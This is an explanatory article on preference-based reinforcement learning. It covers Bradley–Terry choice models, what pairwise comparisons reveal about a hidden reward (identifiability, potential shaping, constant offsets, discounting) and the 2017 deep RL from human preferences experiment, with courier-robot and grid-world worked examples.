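# Learning a task from preference comparisons alone: what preferences over cumulative return reveal about a hidden reward

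## Tasks, returns, comparisons and the question of identifiability

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches an agent a task through comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after every step and learns to maximise the total. In the preference-based version, a person, or a program standing in for one, compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns only from these choices. The method suits tasks where good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, such as steering a swarm of robots or answering questions in plain language.

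Most versions of the method assume that a numerical reward lies behind the preferences. The learner tries to reconstruct this hidden reward, usually in order to run ordinary reinforcement learning on the reconstruction. How well this can work depends partly on the algorithm and partly on the information in the comparisons. Some changes to a reward leave every comparison unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine which version is the real one. Whether this matters depends on how the learned reward will be used.

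### A small delivery task

The standard description of a task is the Markov decision process. It specifies a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything before the current state.) It also specifies a starting state, a discount factor and a reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward for each step depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches.

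Suppose a courier robot at a depot has one parcel to deliver. It can take the road, which never fails and needs two moves, first to a lane and then to the customer's door. It can take a shortcut, which needs one move and is equally likely to end at the door or in a ditch. Or it can stand down, which ends the episode immediately. Each move gives a reward of −2, delivering the parcel adds 10, and standing down gives 0.

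A trajectory is one run from the starting state to the end of the episode, and this task allows four of them. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The road gives rewards of −2 and then 8, so its return is 6. A shortcut that works returns 8, one that ends in the ditch returns −2, and standing down returns 0. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t, counting from 0, by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, the road's return is −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2. The arithmetic is easier without a discount, so γ is 1 from now on.

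Labellers often see only a clip, a short piece of a trajectory, which can make the trajectory look better than it is. For example, the second half of the road, from the lane to the door, has a return of 8, the same as a successful shortcut, because the clip leaves out the earlier move that lowers the road's return.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the average return it earns. Always taking the road has a value of 6. Always taking the shortcut has a value of 3, because it returns 8 half the time and −2 the other half. Always standing down has a value of 0. Always taking the road is therefore the optimal policy, even though the highest return in a single run comes from the shortcut.

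### From returns to choices and back

Now hide the rewards. A labeller watches a successful shortcut and a road delivery and picks one. Researchers usually assume that the pick follows the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

Here G is the return, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the return gap. When the returns are equal, each run is preferred with probability 0.5. The shortcut's return is higher than the road's by 8 − 6 = 2, so the shortcut is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, and roughly 12 labels in 100 will favour the slower run.

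The formula can also be inverted, and most of what follows depends on this. Taking the log-odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes the logistic function, and the log-odds of 0.88 are about 2. If 881 of a thousand labels on this pair favored the shortcut, someone could work out a return gap of about 2 without seeing any rewards. The gap is cardinal information because it measures how much better one run is, whereas the fact that the shortcut was preferred more often is only ordinal.

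Gaps also add across comparisons, so the odds multiply. The odds for the shortcut over the road are e² to 1, about 7.4, and the odds for the road over standing down are e⁶ to 1, about 403. Under the model, the odds for the shortcut over standing down must then be the product, about 2,981 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, retell an argument from 1955 that this multiplication rule is enough to produce the whole model. If the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C always equal those of A over C, then each item must have a number, and the log-odds of one item over another must be the difference between their numbers.

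That the number is a sum of rewards is a second assumption, which that argument does not establish. People may violate it while satisfying the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge a clip by how far it departs from optimal behaviour.

Many papers multiply the return gap by a factor β, where a larger β means a more consistent labeller. Doubling β has the same effect on the choices as doubling every reward, so Knox and colleagues mostly leave β out. Setting β to 1 defines one unit of return as the gap at which 73% of labels go to the better run.

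### Fitting a reward to labels

A learner usually has one label on each of many pairs, rather than many labels on one pair, so it needs a function that covers them all. Typically, a neural network assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The sum of these numbers along a clip is its estimated return, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two estimated returns into a predicted probability that the labeller prefers one clip to the other. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The sum of these losses over the data set is the cross-entropy loss, which training adjusts the network to reduce.

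Suppose that in the courier task 88 of 100 labels favour the shortcut over the road, and let d be the estimated return of the shortcut minus that of the road. The loss is 69.3 at d = 0 and 36.7 at d = 2, but it rises to 60.7 at d = 5 because the model now gives the 12 dissenting labels very low probability. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share. Each label shifts the estimate in proportion to how badly the model predicted it, so a label to which the model already gave 99% probability has almost no effect. The shift applies to the sum of rewards over the clip, so a single label doesn't show which step deserves the credit.

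If all 100 labels favour the shortcut, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that rules this out. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that a judge has preferred at least once to an item in the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the same condition as a strongly connected comparison graph, and notes that the Bradley–Terry fit then determines the items' scores up to an additive constant.

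This recipe is still the common one. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses this loss to fit a separate reward model for each user. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that, even if the Bradley–Terry assumption is false, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between distributions), and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. If the true probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form, the fit recovers them, but inferring a reward from them is a further step.

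### Where the pieces came from

In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to turn inconsistent judgments into a scale for qualities with no obvious unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. People who compare the same two specimens twice do not always give the same answer. Thurstone assumed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a bell curve, and calculated the distance between two specimens from the share of judgments favoring each. The unit is the spread of one specimen's impressions. When all specimens fluctuate equally, an 88% majority puts two specimens about 1.7 units apart, while the logistic model would give 2. Neither figure is more correct, because the two models use different units. Thurstone acknowledged that the origin of the scale is arbitrary and that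 the choice of unit is a convention.

Hamilton and colleagues trace the logistic version to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. It got its present name after Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's later review *Paired Comparisons* lists uses in food technology, marketing research and sport. In 1959 Luce derived the same model from an axiom about choice. Under this axiom, the chance of picking an item from a small set equals its chance in the full set divided by the combined chance, also in the full set, of all the items in the small set. This gives every item a positive strength, fixed only up to a common multiplier. A return is the logarithm of such a strength, so multiplying all the strengths by one number adds the same constant to all the returns.

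Researchers began using comparisons in reinforcement learning around 2011, when Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues described their *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* as a first step toward combining the field with preference learning. They used rankings of the actions available in a state. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) used rankings of whole trajectories. The robot demonstrates a new behaviour, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the learner fits a weighted sum of trajectory features so that the preferred behaviour in each pair scores higher by a margin of 1 where possible. The margin of 1 is a convention, because a ranking has no unit. On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling a cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

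Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, instead used short clips that start from the same state, ten steps long in most of their tasks. A simulated expert compared the clips and erred more often when the choice was close. The learner saw no rewards, but the expert judged clips by their closeness to a target policy, so the preferences reflected a hidden policy rather than a hidden reward. By 2017, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues could tabulate several rival losses in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, citing Christiano and colleagues (2017) for the logistic one.

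### Recovering what, exactly?

If two rewards would produce the same labels with the same probabilities, no learner can tell them apart from the labels. Skalse and colleagues base their definition of identifiability on this. They group together rewards that produce the same distribution of data. Even with unlimited data, a learner can identify only the group that contains the true reward. A change that turns one member of a group into another is called an invariance of the data, and a list of these invariances describes how identifiable the reward is.

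The same test works for any use of the reward. Data are sufficient for a purpose if every two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. Sufficiency therefore depends on which of four results one wants: the reward itself, the ranking of trajectories by return, the ranking of policies by value, or the set of optimal policies. Even in the courier example, two rewards can agree on one of these and differ on another. Each column below is a possible reward.

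| | Hidden reward | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the road | −2 + 8 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 | −2 + 8 = 6 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| Return of the shortcut, reaching the door | 8 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Return of standing down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of the shortcut, ending in the ditch | −2 | −2 | −12 | −2 |
| Value of always taking the shortcut | 3 | 3 | −2 | 9 |
| Policies, best first | road, shortcut, stand down | road, shortcut, stand down | road, stand down, shortcut | shortcut, road, stand down |

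All four columns rank the trajectories in the same order. Reward A shifts 3 units from the second road move to the first, an instance of potential shaping. The return of every whole run is unchanged, so comparisons of whole runs cannot reveal the shift, and every policy's expected return stays the same. Comparisons of clips could reveal it, because the return of the lane-to-door clip drops from 8 to 5. A labeller who used to find that clip as good as a successful shortcut would now prefer the shortcut 95% of the time.

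Reward B keeps the optimal policy but reverses the order of the other two, while Reward C changes the optimal policy. A labeller who never errs would give the same answers under either reward as under the hidden one. Bradley–Terry labels would distinguish both from the hidden reward, because people prefer standing down over the ditch only 88% of the time under the hidden reward, but almost always under Reward B.

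Researchers disagree about which of the four a learner needs. Wirth and colleagues consider it sufficient to find a reward with the same optimal policy as the true one. Knox and colleagues build this into their definition, calling a preference model identifiable when the fitted reward always has the same set of optimal policies as the hidden one. Skalse and colleagues more cautiously suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, because reinforcement learning algorithms often miss the optimum. The courier example supports their caution. If training never discovers the road, a robot that learned Reward B will stand down, even though the shortcut is worth 3 more under the hidden reward.

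Ambiguity is therefore harmful only when it affects the result one needs. Knox and colleagues give an example in a grid world where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every step's reward, each step gives +1 and the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. When labellers compare only clips of equal length, this offset adds the same amount to both sides and leaves every choice probability unchanged. The labels then fit both tasks equally well, even though the tasks have opposite solutions. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, the offset is harmless because it raises every policy's return by the same amount. If labellers compare whole runs of different lengths, as they could with the courier, the offset affects the labels. For example, subtracting 4 from every step's reward would increase the successful shortcut's lead over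 the road from 2 to 6.

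## The 2017 experiment with simulated robots and Atari games

Until 2017, preference-based reinforcement learning had mostly worked on small problems, or on problems where someone had already chosen the features that mattered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) scaled it up to simulated robots and Atari games. The agents never saw the reward and learned instead from people who watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. On many of the tasks, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and one simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward.

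### The training loop

The system trains two neural networks side by side. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which assigns a number to each step based on what the agent observed and did. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips out of this behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks one, calls a tie or gives up on comparing them. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards the pairs that the person gave up on.
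3. The reward model trains on the comparisons so far, using the cross-entropy loss described earlier.

As the policy improved, it produced new kinds of behaviour for people to compare. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task), and the Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. To select pairs of clips for comparison, the system trained three copies of the reward model on different samples of the labels and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most. This method was crude, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

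Collecting labels throughout training mattered more. When the team collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the agent soon began behaving in ways the labels didn't cover. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to very long rallies.

Most of the labellers were contractors, who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen", to judge only what they saw in the clip and, for Atari, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions encourage people to judge a clip by its summed reward, as the Bradley–Terry fit assumes they do.

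### How well it worked

For most of the experiments, the team used standard tasks with a known reward and hid that reward from the learner. They could then score the learned policy on the true reward and compare it with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They also used a synthetic labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although the results varied more. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. The team guessed that this was because the learned reward gives credit earlier, to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. Human labels were typically between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. They did better than synthetic labels only for a four-legged robot called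 Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The human results are less certain because each comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average five, and because one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks.

The Atari results were more mixed. In Pong and BeamRider, training on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to training on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agent approached that level more slowly, and in Breakout and Space Invaders it never reached it. The team also collected 5,500 human labels for each of the seven games. Training on these often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, human labels beat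 training on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

The human comparisons took between half an hour and five hours per task, at three to five seconds each. Even in Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or about 0.55%. Partly because the clips were short, the team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which experts ranked whole trajectories, for less than ten times as much human time.

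The researchers labelled the backflip comparisons themselves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the one-legged Hopper robot could flip, land upright and do it again. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300. The team had no true reward for scoring these behaviours, so the evidence is video of the agents.

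The experiment tested policies, so it is only weak evidence about whether the learned reward resembled the hidden one. When a learned reward trains a better agent than the true reward does, the two are presumably different functions. Comparisons were often enough to find a good policy, which is a weaker result than recovering the reward.

### What has changed since

Many recent methods try to use fewer labels. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only ten comparisons per task, choosing the pairs of trajectories from an existing dataset that would do most to identify the best policy. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had the agent learn a model of its environment and plan towards behaviour it was uncertain about. Averaged over training on ten manipulation tasks, its success rate was 76%, against 63% for a version without this exploration, though a program supplied the labels.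 *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead trained labellers to judge clips by summed reward. Their answers then matched summed reward more closely, even on a new task, but this didn't reliably lead to better policies.

The first two methods still fit a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, and Nabail and colleagues state that preferences can't distinguish the true reward from others that would produce the same preferences. The 2017 team had to work around the same gaps, and three of their design choices make the most sense as ways to do that.

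### The missing zero point

The first choice was to normalise the learned reward by shifting it to a mean of zero and rescaling it to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The rescaling mostly affects settings such as the learning rate, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are better. The shift needs more care, because the comparisons contain no information about where zero should be.

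To see why, add a constant c to the reward of every step. A clip of k steps gains kc. If clips A and B both have k steps, the difference between their returns becomes

(G(A) + kc) − (G(B) + kc) = G(A) − G(B)

The constant c cancels, so the labels don't determine its value. Discounting doesn't change this, since both clips then gain the same amount, c(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)). The network's initial weights and the regularisation therefore determine the offset more or less by accident. Normalisation sets the offset by a fixed rule instead, but that rule isn't derived from the labels either.

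In the grid world from the previous section, an offset of 2 per step reverses the task:

| | True reward, −1 per step | Learned reward, +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 3 steps | −3 | +3 |
| Wander for 10 steps | −10 | +10 |
| Any two-step clip | −2 | +2 |
| Chance of preferring one two-step clip to another | 50% | 50% |

In this example the labels are random because all two-step clips have the same return, but more informative labels wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose one step in ten crosses a puddle and gives −3 instead of −1. People will tend to prefer dry clips, and with enough labels the learner will infer that a dry step is better than a wet one by 2. The average reward is −1.2, so shifting the mean to zero turns a dry step into +0.2 and a wet one into −1.8. Three dry steps to the goal then return 0.6, while ten dry steps of wandering return 2. The normalised reward therefore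 favours avoiding the goal, even though the learner got every difference between steps right.

An offset in the other direction can make the agent end the episode too soon. Suppose the goal is three steps away and returns −3, while a ditch one step away also ends the episode and returns −5. The goal is the better choice. But if the learned reward is 2 too low at every step, the goal returns −9 and the ditch −7, so the agent drives into the ditch.

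### Why the episodes had a fixed length

In all these examples, the offset c matters because the agent can affect how many steps it takes. The offset is harmless if every episode has the same length. It is also harmless in a task that never ends and has a discount factor γ below 1, because it adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to the value of every policy. At the Atari experiment's discount factor of 0.99, that amount is 100c.

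Adding a constant to every step's reward no longer changes the ranking of behaviors in the goal task if every episode lasts ten steps and waiting at the goal gives 0. Reaching the goal in three steps and then waiting for seven returns −3, while wandering for all ten returns −10. Adding 2 to every step, including the waiting, changes these returns to 17 and 10, so reaching the goal still ranks higher. People will also see clips of the agent waiting at the goal, which didn't exist when the episode ended there. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they will prefer two steps of waiting to two steps of wandering 88% of the time.

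Christiano and colleagues removed all early endings from the tasks. Some robot tasks normally stop when, for example, the robot falls over. The team let these tasks continue and added a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, effectively turning the game into one continuous episode.

The team's stated reason was slightly different from the one above. They worried that the episode endings would reveal the task. If an episode stops when the robot falls, any constant positive reward will teach it to stay upright without any labels, which would make the comparisons look more informative than they were. The team blanked out the score on the Atari screen for a similar reason.

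This worry and the offset problem both arise because a constant reward, which comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal, determines what the agent does. Whether that helps or hurts depends on whether the episode ends in failure or success. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, warns against tasks of this kind under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". Two of its examples are CartPole, which ends when a pole falls, and MountainCar, which ends when a car reaches the top of a mountain. An agent trained on a constant positive reward would learn to balance the pole, but it would also learn to keep the car from reaching the top. Knox and colleagues suspect that the offset partly explains why researchers so often force tasks to a fixed length, although they knew of nobody who had justified the practice that way.

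### Keeping the early endings

Knox and colleagues also propose a remedy for tasks that do end early. They fix the reward at 0 for every step after the end, and they include clips in which the episode ends partway through. In the goal task, a two-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step has a true return of −1 + 0 = −1, and a two-step clip that wanders has a true return of −2, so people prefer the first clip 73% of the time. If the learned reward is 2 too high before the end, the returns become 1 + 0 = 1 and 2, and the predicted share drops to 27%, so the labels can now reveal the offset.

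Knox and colleagues had people label clips of a delivery van on a grid. Fitting the summed-reward model to all the labels produced a near-optimal policy. Without the pairs that included an early ending, the policy scored −12.7, on a scale where acting at random scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The regret model, which judges a clip by how far it departs from optimal behaviour, led to a score of 0.999 on the same reduced data. An offset that changes which actions are best also changes how far each clip departs from them, so labels that follow the regret model carry information about the offset.

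The remedy assumes that labellers consider the time after the end to be worth nothing. They may value that time if finishing a delivery frees the van for other useful work. The 2017 team faced a version of this question in Atari, and told contractors to treat a clip that starts after the agent's death as average play. Other researchers have set the offset by squashing the reward model's output into a fixed range or by penalising large weights. Knox and colleagues object that these papers don't discuss what such choices assume about the task.

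### Clip length and the discount factor

The 2017 reward model added up the rewards in a clip without discounting, which assumes the labeller is indifferent to when things happen within the clip. The researchers then trained the policies with discount factors of 0.995 for the robots and 0.99 for Atari, which they chose themselves rather than inferring from the labels.

Labels on one-step clips could not have revealed a discount factor, γ. Discounting multiplies the first reward in a clip by γ⁰ = 1, so the return of a one-step clip is its reward, whatever γ is. But γ can change the best policy. Suppose an agent can collect 2 now, or wait one step and collect 3. Waiting is worth 3γ, so it is better only if γ is above 2/3. Labels on one-step clips would show that a reward of 3 exceeds a reward of 2 by 1, whether the labeller is patient or impatient.

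Two-step clips can distinguish between discount factors. If one clip shows "wait, then collect 3" and the other shows "collect 2, then nothing", their discounted returns differ by 3γ − 2, so a labeller with a γ of 0.9 would choose waiting 67% of the time, and one with a γ of 0.5 only 38% of the time. The labels would then reflect how the labeller discounts, which is a complication because psychologists and economists have found that people don't usually discount by a constant factor per step.

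The discount factor stops mattering in one case. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider a learner that assumes labels depend on summed reward when they actually follow the regret model. A perfect fit would then assign a learned reward of exactly 0 to the best action in every state and a negative reward to every other action. The best possible return from any state would be 0, so picking the action with the highest immediate reward would be optimal for every γ. A real fit will miss 0 by a little, and the damage then depends on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If the learned rewards around a loop add up to more than 0, an undiscounted agent does better by circling forever than by finishing, which is the offset problem again.

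Longer clips also reduce the number of comparisons needed. In the robot tasks, the 2017 team would have needed many more to get the same results from single frames. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and with very short ones people spent much of their time working out what was going on. The team chose the shortest clips for which viewing time grew in proportion to length. In simulations with synthetic labels, Knox and colleagues varied the length from 1 to 20 steps and found that longer clips helped the summed-reward fit, especially when the labels were noise-free. They suggest that a longer clip covers more combinations of events but makes it harder to tell which event explains the preference.

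### Answers at random

The third design choice was to assume that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers almost never pick the worse clip when the gap in total reward is large, but Christiano and colleagues thought that real people have some constant chance of error however obvious the answer is. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability, the adjusted probability is 0.05 + 0.9P, which stays between 5% and 95%.

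The labels don't show why someone chose against the favourite. If 5 labels in 100 do so, fitting the plain model gives a return gap of about 2.9. The real gap could be that size, or it could be far larger and five people pressed the wrong key. A slip on an obvious pair also has a large effect on the plain fit. With a gap of 6, as between the road and standing down in the courier task, one wrong label adds 6.0 to the loss, compared with about 3.0 after the adjustment. The team assumed the 10% figure rather than estimating it from the labels.

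It isn't clear how much this adjustment helps with human labels. When Knox and colleagues added a random-answer term to their model of the delivery-van labels, the average loss on held-out labels stayed at 0.620. They had already excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which may have removed many of the careless answers.

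## Unlimited noisy comparisons: recovering reward from choice frequencies

The courier example showed that the log-odds of a choice probability give the return gap. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a reward function a learner can recover from such gaps if it has unlimited labels on every pair. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the learner knows the discount factor γ and the consistency factor β. How much the learner can recover depends on which pairs the labeller compares.

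### Clips of any length

In their Theorem 3.8, the labeller may compare any two clips, whatever their lengths and starting states, including the empty clip, which shows one state and no moves and so has a return of 0. The labels then determine the reward of every step that can happen.

The proof is short. The return of a one-step clip is just the reward r for that step. If p is the probability that the labeller prefers the step to the empty clip, then

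p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βr)), and so r = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p))

In the courier task, with β = 1, the first move along the road has a reward of −2, so about 11.9% of labels favour it over the empty clip, and the log-odds of that frequency are −2. The move from the lane to the door has a reward of 8, and only about one label in 3,000 favours the empty clip. A learner would need a great many labels to measure such a rare event, so the theorem's assumption of an unlimited supply matters.

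Only the rewards for impossible steps remain undetermined. If no action can take the robot straight from the lane to the ditch, no clip shows that step, and its reward could be any number.

### Whole runs

Most people would find it easier to judge a complete delivery than a single move, so suppose the labeller compares only whole runs that begin in one of the task's starting states. The learner can pick one run as a reference and compare every other run with it. The log-odds of the labeller choosing a run over the reference equal that run's return minus the reference's return, so the learner knows every run's return up to one shared constant.

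Many rewards can produce the same returns, and potential shaping describes how they differ. Ng, Harada and Russell studied this change in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It assigns a number Φ to each state, with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each step. Over a clip that visits states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the additions come to

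[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for the states between the first and last cancel, because each appears twice with opposite signs. In a whole run the last state's term vanishes too, either because the episode ends there and Φ is 0, or because the run never ends and γⁿ shrinks to 0. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ has the same value k at every starting state, every return falls by k and no comparison changes.

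On a path from a start state through a middle state to an end state, with γ = 0.9, one reward function gives 0 and then 10. Setting Φ to 5 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere changes the first reward to 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second to 10 − 5 = 5.

| | Rewards 0, 10 | Rewards 4.5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the whole run | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Chance of preferring it to a run worth 8 | 73% | 73% |
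| Chance of preferring the first step to the empty clip | 50% | 98.9% |

Comparisons of whole runs can never separate these two rewards, but comparing the first step with the empty clip separates them easily.

Φ must be equal at all the starting states because the labeller can compare runs that start in different places. If Φ is 2 at one depot and 0 at another, the returns of runs from the first depot fall by 2. If a labeller used to choose equally often between two runs, one from each depot, they would now choose the first depot's run only 12% of the time. If both runs in every pair share a start, Φ can take a different value at each starting state without changing the choice frequencies.

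Theorem 3.9 states that shaping with equal starting potentials is the only ambiguity, apart from arbitrary rewards on steps that no run reaches. To see why, suppose that two rewards, R and R′, give returns that differ by the same k on every whole run, and that some run reaches a state s after n steps. Any run that begins with those n steps has a return equal to the return of those steps plus γⁿ times the return from s onwards. The first n steps always contribute the same difference, and the total difference is always k, so the difference in the return from s onwards must also be the same, whatever the agent does next. This difference, written Φ(s), equals k at every start and 0 at every end.

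Now take one step from s to s′. Under either reward, the return from s is the reward for the step plus γ times the return from s′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

R′(step) = R(step) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is potential shaping.

This ambiguity does not matter while the agent stays in the same environment. Shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states, so their ranking does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell had already proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies.

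Skalse and colleagues also asked what a learner could recover if it saw the exact return of every whole run. Their Theorem 3.7 gives almost the same answer, except that Φ must be 0 at every start. With unlimited labels and a known noise model, a learner that sees noisy comparisons instead of exact returns therefore loses only one number, k. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows the same approach for tasks with several objectives, first finding the rewards that produce the same comparisons and then examining what a learner can still guarantee.

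### Where the constant offset went

The clips in the 2017 experiment all had the same length, so comparing them couldn't reveal a constant c added to every reward. Theorem 3.8 also allows clips of different lengths. Adding c raises the return of a one-step clip by c but leaves the empty clip's return at 0, so comparisons between the two reveal c.

Showing what happens after an episode ends has the same effect. Skalse and colleagues treat a finished episode as staying in its last state forever with a reward of 0. Each step after the end therefore has the same return as an empty clip. This is why Knox and colleagues could recover the offset from equal-length clips once some included an early ending.

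When whole runs are compared, the offset stays hidden only where it is harmless. In a task that never ends, adding c to every step's reward is the same as potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. For γ = 0.9 and c = 2, Φ is −20. If episodes can end, Φ must be 0 at the end, so a constant potential no longer works, and comparing runs of different lengths reveals the offset. If all runs have the same length, the offset is again potential shaping, with a Φ that depends on how many steps remain. The offset is dangerous in the grid world because the clips have equal lengths, which hides it, but the episodes vary in length.

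Comparisons of equal-length clips can also leave more than a constant in the reward undetermined. For example, in an undiscounted task on a chessboard, every move might change the colour of the agent's square. Adding 1 to the reward for every move off a white square and subtracting 1 for every move off a black one would then leave the return of every two-step clip unchanged, because each clip contains one move of each kind. Skalse and colleagues left open what a learner can recover when clips have a minimum and maximum length.

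### Labellers who look ahead

Theorem 3.8 assumes that a labeller judges a one-step clip by the reward for that step alone. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what is likely to happen next. A chess player who cares only about winning may still prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. In their model, a labeller judges a clip by its return plus an estimate V of the future return from the clip's last state.

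An empty clip at state s is now worth V(s), and a single step from s to s′ is worth r + V(s′). The log-odds therefore give r + V(s′) − V(s), which is the reward after potential shaping with Φ = V and no discounting.

Suppose a labeller knows the courier task well and expects the robot to act optimally from wherever a clip stops. The depot is then worth 6, the lane 8, and the door and the ditch 0, since the episode ends there. A learner who applied the formula from Theorem 3.8 would recover a reward of −2 + 8 − 6 = 0 for the first road move instead of −2, and 8 + 0 − 8 = 0 for the move to the door instead of 8. It would still rank the policies correctly, with the road at 0, the shortcut at −3 and standing down at −6, each 6 below its true value.

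The good result depends on the clips starting in the same state. When the starts differ, V no longer cancels, and no assignment of rewards to steps fits all the labels. Marklund and Van Roy warn that fitting summed reward to such labels will not generally recover the labeller's goals. They propose fitting r and V together, and show that this can recover the goals even if the labeller has false beliefs about the environment.

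A simple test would be to have people choose between two empty clips at different states. They will be indifferent if they judge clips by summed reward, but will pick the more promising position if they look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 experiment as evidence that people look ahead, because the learned reward seemed to give credit for reward still to come. But Christiano and colleagues offered that explanation for their results with synthetic labels, which came from a program that judged only the reward within the clip. The early credit may therefore have come from how the reward was fitted rather than from the labellers.

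### Labellers who discount differently

Shaping cancels neatly only if the labeller discounts by the same factor at every step. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) cite extensive research suggesting that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). They describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home gives 0.

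With k = 1, joining, exercising and enjoying the benefits returns −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, while joining and then going home returns −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller who sees both whole runs prefers exercise 88% of the time. Without the first step, which both runs share, exercising and enjoying the benefits returns −16 + 15 = −1 and going home returns 0, so the labeller prefers exercise only 27% of the time.

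A labeller with a fixed discount factor could not reverse a preference like this, because removing a shared first step only divides the gap in return by γ. If a learner assumes a fixed factor, the labels on clips would therefore contradict the labels on whole runs.

### The unit of reward

Doubling β has the same effect on the choices as doubling every reward, so a learner that doesn't know β can recover the reward only up to a positive multiplier, in addition to the ambiguities above. Zhang and Ying (2025) note in *Sign-SZPO* that methods based on the Bradley–Terry model usually assume they know this constant, which represents the labeller's expertise.

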